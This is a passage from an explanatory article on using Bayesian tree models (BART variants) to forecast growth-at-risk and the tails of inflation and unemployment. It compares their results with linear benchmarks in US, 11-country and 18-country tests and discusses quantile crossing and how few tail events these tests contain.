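For growth-at-risk, the trees' forecasts of the 10 percent quantile of growth were 2 percent less accurate than the benchmark's at one and four quarters ahead, and only 4 percent more accurate at 12. The gains for growth were larger in the upper tail, but growth-at-risk is rarely estimated to study that tail. These results fit the argument of Carriero, Clark and Marcellino that stochastic volatility already captures much of the downside risk.

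The trees improved forecasts of high unemployment, the tail that matters most to policymakers. Their forecasts of the 90 percent quantile were 6 to 7 percent more accurate one and four quarters ahead, but the gain disappeared at longer horizons.

The upper tail of inflation has both the worst result in the table and the best. fullBART was 18 percent worse than the benchmark at one quarter but 46 percent better at 12. Other methods also did well at the longest horizon:

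| Variable and quantile, 12 quarters ahead | fullBART | BAVART | Bayesian quantile regression | Small VAR with drifting coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth, 10% | 0.96 | 0.95 | 1.15 | 1.01 |
| GDP growth, 90% | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| Inflation, 10% | 0.93 | 0.82 | 1.89 | 1.03 |
| Inflation, 90% | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| Unemployment, 10% | 0.97 | 0.97 | 1.01 | 1.13 |
| Unemployment, 90% | 1.01 | 1.00 | 1.18 | 0.99 |

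For the upper tail of inflation, the small VAR with drifting coefficients matched fullBART. Quantile regression came close, and it was slightly better than fullBART for the upper tail of growth. But its results varied widely. Its score for the lower tail of inflation was 89 percent worse than the benchmark's, and its one-quarter-ahead score for the upper tail was 143 percent worse. The tree models had no failures that large. Estimating each tail separately from more than 100 predictors seems unreliable, even with strong shrinkage.

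### What the inflation gain rewards

The benchmark's average score for the 90 percent quantile of inflation was 0.43 at 12 quarters ahead. When an outcome lies below this quantile, the score is a tenth of the gap between the two. If nearly all outcomes lay below it, the benchmark's quantile was on average about 4.3 percentage points above actual inflation. With inflation at 2 percent, the benchmark would have given a 10 percent probability to inflation above 6.3 percent. For fullBART, the same calculation gives a threshold of 4.3 percent.

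This is probably because the estimation samples include the high inflation of the 1970s and early 1980s. Long-horizon forecasts from a linear VAR with constant coefficients return to the sample average, which was too high for the decades after 1997. Drifting coefficients can follow inflation downward, and trees can forecast differently when past inflation is low. Both improve upper-tail forecasts by predicting lower inflation, which is consistent with the finding that most of the joint gain came from the mean.

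The test therefore mainly rewarded models that predicted less risk of high inflation, and it ended just before inflation surged in 2021. If inflation had reached 8 percent while the benchmark's quantile was still 6.3 and fullBART's was still 4.3, the benchmark would have scored 1.53 and fullBART 3.33. That one quarter would have cancelled fullBART's gains from nine ordinary quarters.

Later evidence on BART and inflation is mixed. Marcellino and Pfarrhofer found that BART predicted the US inflation surge well, whereas Taveeapiradeecharoen and Aunsri found very large errors for Thailand in 2022–2024. Neither study focused on the upper tail of the forecast distribution. *Dynamic Bayesian regression quantile synthesis for forecasting outlook-at-risk* (Kobayashi, Sugasawa and colleagues, 2026) forecasts quantiles of US inflation, but its inflation test stops in 2019 and does not include a tree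 model.

### Scenarios for financial stress

A forecaster can also ask how the tails would change if financial conditions worsened. Clark and colleagues did this with the Chicago Fed's National Financial Conditions Index, which rises when conditions tighten. They chose 21 values of the index, from its historical minimum to its maximum, and forecast the other series with the index held at each value over the forecast horizon. They compared fullBART with a linear VAR, using hBART for the variance in both.

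Before the Great Recession, the choice of value hardly affected the tails. In forecasts made since then, tight conditions clearly lowered the 5 percent quantile of growth but not the 95 percent quantile, the same asymmetry Adrian and coauthors found. Tight conditions also raised unemployment, more strongly in fullBART than in the linear VAR. They raised the upper tail of inflation and left the lower tail almost unchanged.

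fullBART's forecast distributions for unemployment in the last quarter of 2008 and the first of 2009 had two clear peaks, even when the index was set to a favorable value. Tighter conditions moved the mean somewhat and greatly widened the distribution. The index again made a large difference to the forecasts for the first quarter of 2020, but little difference to those for the next two quarters.

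The ordinary forecasts, which did not fix the index, showed little downside asymmetry. This is compatible with the earlier result because the index is rarely near its extremes. To see when nonlinear effects mattered, Clark and colleagues compared fullBART's forecast distributions with those from a linear approximation of the same model. The distributions were nearly the same in calm periods but differed during the financial crisis and the pandemic, most of all for inflation and at long horizons.

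The scenarios describe associations in past data, so they do not show what would happen if financial stress rose for a new reason. The most extreme values of the index also occurred in only a few episodes.

### Trees for a single quantile

Trees can also take the direct route. The usual Bayesian approach gives the errors an asymmetric Laplace distribution. For quantile $\tau$ its density is

$$p(\varepsilon)=\frac{\tau(1-\tau)}{\sigma}\exp\left(-\frac{\varepsilon\,(\tau-1\{\varepsilon<0\})}{\sigma}\right)$$

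The numerator inside the exponential is the quantile score, so functions with a low total score have a high likelihood. Economists use this distribution to direct the model to the right quantile, not because they believe growth follows it.

The density does not fit BART's tree updates, which need normal noise, but an auxiliary variable $v$ solves the problem. If $v$ has an exponential distribution with mean $\sigma$, then the error is normal once $v$ is known:

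$$\varepsilon \mid v \sim N\left(\frac{1-2\tau}{\tau(1-\tau)}\,v,\ \frac{2\sigma}{\tau(1-\tau)}\,v\right)$$

The algorithm draws a value of $v$ for each observation, subtracts the corresponding mean from the outcome and updates the trees by ordinary backfitting. Observations with a large $v$ have a large variance, so they get less weight in the tree updates.

### Growth-at-risk in 11 economies

The same five economists who ran the US test applied this method to nine European countries, the United Kingdom and the United States.

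 Clark, Huber and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Growth-at-Risk Using a Multicountry Nonparametric Quantile Factor Model*, estimated 11 quantiles from 5 to 95 percent. For country $i$ and quantile $\tau$, their tree model is

$$y_{it} = g_{i\tau}(x_{it}) + \lambda_{i\tau}\,f_{\tau t} + \varepsilon_{i\tau t}$$

Each $g_{i\tau}$ is a sum of 250 trees, so one forecast horizon uses 30,250 trees. The factor $f_{\tau t}$ is a shock common to all countries, with stochastic volatility and a separate loading $\lambda_{i\tau}$ for each country. The predictors are last quarter's growth and the European Central Bank's index of financial stress, either for one country or for all 11. Some versions add a linear function to the trees, and others replace the trees with a linear function.

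Including other countries is meant to ease the shortage of tail observations. The first estimation sample has 60 quarters, so only about three observations per country lie below the 5 percent quantile.

The benchmark is the linear quantile regression of Adrian and coauthors, estimated separately for each country, and the test runs from 1990 to 2021. The version with trees, data from all countries and the common factor was the most accurate overall. One quarter ahead, its CRPS was better than the benchmark's in every country. When the score gave more weight to the lower tail, this version was better in every country except the United States, where it was 2 percent worse. When the score gave more weight to the upper tail, it was about 20 percent better in France and Italy. For average growth over four quarters, its lower-tail forecasts were better than the benchmark's in eight of the 11 countries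 but worse in the United States, the United Kingdom and Denmark.

The pandemic contributed a good deal to these gains. The tree models also beat the benchmark in most countries before 2020, but their lead in the lower tail was smaller. In several countries, a linear quantile regression with data from all countries had forecast the upper tail well until then. But in its forecasts for the last quarter of 2020, the linear model extended the strong rebound that had just occurred and predicted far too much growth, especially in the upper quantiles. The trees reacted much less. Their predictions are flat for extreme values, which helped here but is a weakness when a slump deepens.

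The trees also revealed a threshold in the effect of financial stress in the US data. In the version with only domestic predictors, the 5 and 10 percent quantiles of growth fell roughly linearly as the stress index rose to about 1.5. Above that value the effect became much stronger, then leveled off. The relation was close to linear toward the center of the distribution. The threshold was much weaker when the model included data from other countries, so part of it may reflect global stress that the domestic predictors did not capture.

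This test compares trees with linear quantile regressions, so it does not settle the argument about stochastic volatility. It leaves out a linear model that forecasts the whole distribution and lets the variance change over time, the benchmark that was hard to beat for the lower tail of US growth.

### BART as a rival in 18 countries

Kobayashi and colleagues tested the multicountry tree model on different data, forecasting growth in 18 countries, including India, Mexico and South Africa, from 2010 to the third quarter of 2023. They compared it with three linear quantile models whose coefficients drift over time. They also combined the quantile forecasts of all four models, using weights that change over time. One version treats each country separately, and the other links the weights across countries through common factors. The table gives total CRPS relative to the tree model, so values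 above one mean that the tree model was better.

| Method | Quarterly growth | Average growth over four quarters |
|---|---|---|
| Three linear quantile models (range) | 1.03–1.08 | 0.80–0.87 |
| Combination, separate countries | 1.03 | 0.90 |
| Combination, linked countries | 0.93 | 0.76 |

For quarterly growth, the tree model beat all three linear models overall, and it beat the simplest of them in 12 of the 18 countries. But the linear models had been ahead for most of the 2010s and lost their lead only in 2020. For average growth over four quarters, the tree model was clearly the worst method. Kobayashi and colleagues appear to forecast this average one quarter ahead, in which case three of its four quarters are already known. That would make the series very persistent, which is difficult for trees.

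The tree model's 10 percent quantiles were notably higher than those of the other models, and the uncertainty around them stayed large long after the pandemic shock. The tree model used only the predictors of the simplest linear model, without the financial stress index and the foreign data that had helped in the 11-country test.

The linked combination forecast quarterly growth more accurately than the tree model in 17 of the 18 countries. The tree model is one of the combination's inputs, so this result is not evidence for leaving trees out. After 2020, the combination gave the tree model more weight in the upper quantiles for Japan and the United States.

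### Quantiles that cross

Forecasting each quantile with a separate model can produce inconsistent results. One model might put the 5 percent quantile of growth at −1.2 percent while another puts the 10 percent quantile at −1.5 percent. Together they imply a 5 percent chance of growth below −1.2 percent and a 10 percent chance of growth below −1.5 percent, which is impossible because any growth rate below −1.5 percent is also below −1.2 percent. Such inconsistencies, known as quantile crossings, are most likely in the tails, where each estimate rests on few observations.

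Sorting the forecasts removes the contradiction. Swapping the two values lowers the sum of their quantile scores by 0.015, whether growth turns out to be 2 percent or −3 percent. Sorting never raises this sum, but it leaves the two models that produced the forecasts inconsistent with each other.

Implicit quantile BART avoids crossing by estimating all quantiles in one model. *Generative Regression with IQ-BART* treats the quantile level $\tau$ as another predictor and adds artificial values of it to the data, so the trees can split on both $\tau$ and economic variables. For example, a tree could subtract two points from growth when financial stress is high and $\tau$ is below 0.1, and leave the other quantiles unchanged. The prior requires the function to be nondecreasing in $\tau$, much as monotone BART restricts the effect of a predictor on stock returns. Neighboring quantiles share information,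 so the 5 percent quantile does not depend only on the few observations below it. The model produces a posterior distribution for the whole quantile function.

Wenkel and colleagues note that the artificial data can make this method slow in large samples. Their own method uses a copula, a function that describes how variables depend on each other separately from the distribution of each one. It works as follows:

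1. Estimate the overall distribution of the outcome from past data, ignoring the predictors.
2. Replace each outcome with the value that has the same rank in a standard normal distribution. A growth rate at the 5th percentile of its history becomes −1.64.
3. Fit BART to these normal values, up to a scale factor that the model estimates.
4. Forecast a normal distribution on this scale and convert its quantiles back into growth rates.

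Suppose the forecast for the normal value has a mean of −0.66 and a standard deviation of 0.66. Its 5th percentile, median and 95th percentile correspond to the 4th, 25th and 67th percentiles of past growth. If those percentiles are −3, 1.2 and 3.4 percent, the lower tail of the growth forecast is almost twice as long as the upper tail. The quantiles cannot cross because the conversion in the last step preserves their order. The trees also need no special prior.

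On five data sets with 506 to 515,345 observations, the copula method had a better average quantile score than standard BART and two other methods at every quantile. Even the smallest has more than twice as many observations as a typical quarterly sample.

The method has two limitations for growth-at-risk. Given the model's unknowns, the predictors affect the forecast only through the mean of the normal value, so two quarters with the same mean must have the same spread, even if one falls during a banking panic. The tails also come from the estimated distribution of past outcomes, so the method has little basis for predicting a collapse deeper than any on record.

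### How few tail events a test contains

The US test covers 96 quarters. If a model's 10 percent quantile is correct, about ten one-quarter-ahead outcomes should fall below it, but anything from four to 15 would be consistent with chance, even if the quarters were independent. A model could easily pass this check even if growth really fell below its 10 percent quantile only 5 percent of the time. For the 5 percent quantile, only about five outcomes should fall below it. At the 12-quarter horizon, successive forecasts also share most of their shocks, so a single recession can produce several misses in a row.

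A single quarter can account for much of the average score. The benchmark's score for the 10 percent quantile of annualized growth one quarter ahead averaged 0.87, which sums to about 84 over all quarters. If a model had put this quantile at −1 percent in a quarter when growth was −30 percent, that quarter alone would have added 26 to the model's total. The US results changed little when the pandemic was excluded, which is reassuring, but excluding it leaves even fewer tail events from which to judge the models.

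Adding countries to a panel adds fewer independent tail events than their number suggests, because deep recessions often hit many countries at once. In the 11-country study, Clark and colleagues estimated that the common factor explained 77 to 87 percent of the variance of the shocks at the 5 percent quantile. As a rough guide, if the shocks to any two countries have a correlation of 0.8, an average over 11 countries is about as informative as an average over 1.2 independent countries. The panel can still help the model estimate how growth responds to stress, but it provides far fewer than 11 independent tests of the tail forecasts.

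Besher and colleagues list forecasting extreme events among the unresolved problems of probabilistic forecasting. For macroeconomic data, better methods can solve only part of this problem. When the evidence comes from two or three recessions, differences of a few percent in tail scores, such as those for the lower tail of US growth, are too small to rank models with confidence.
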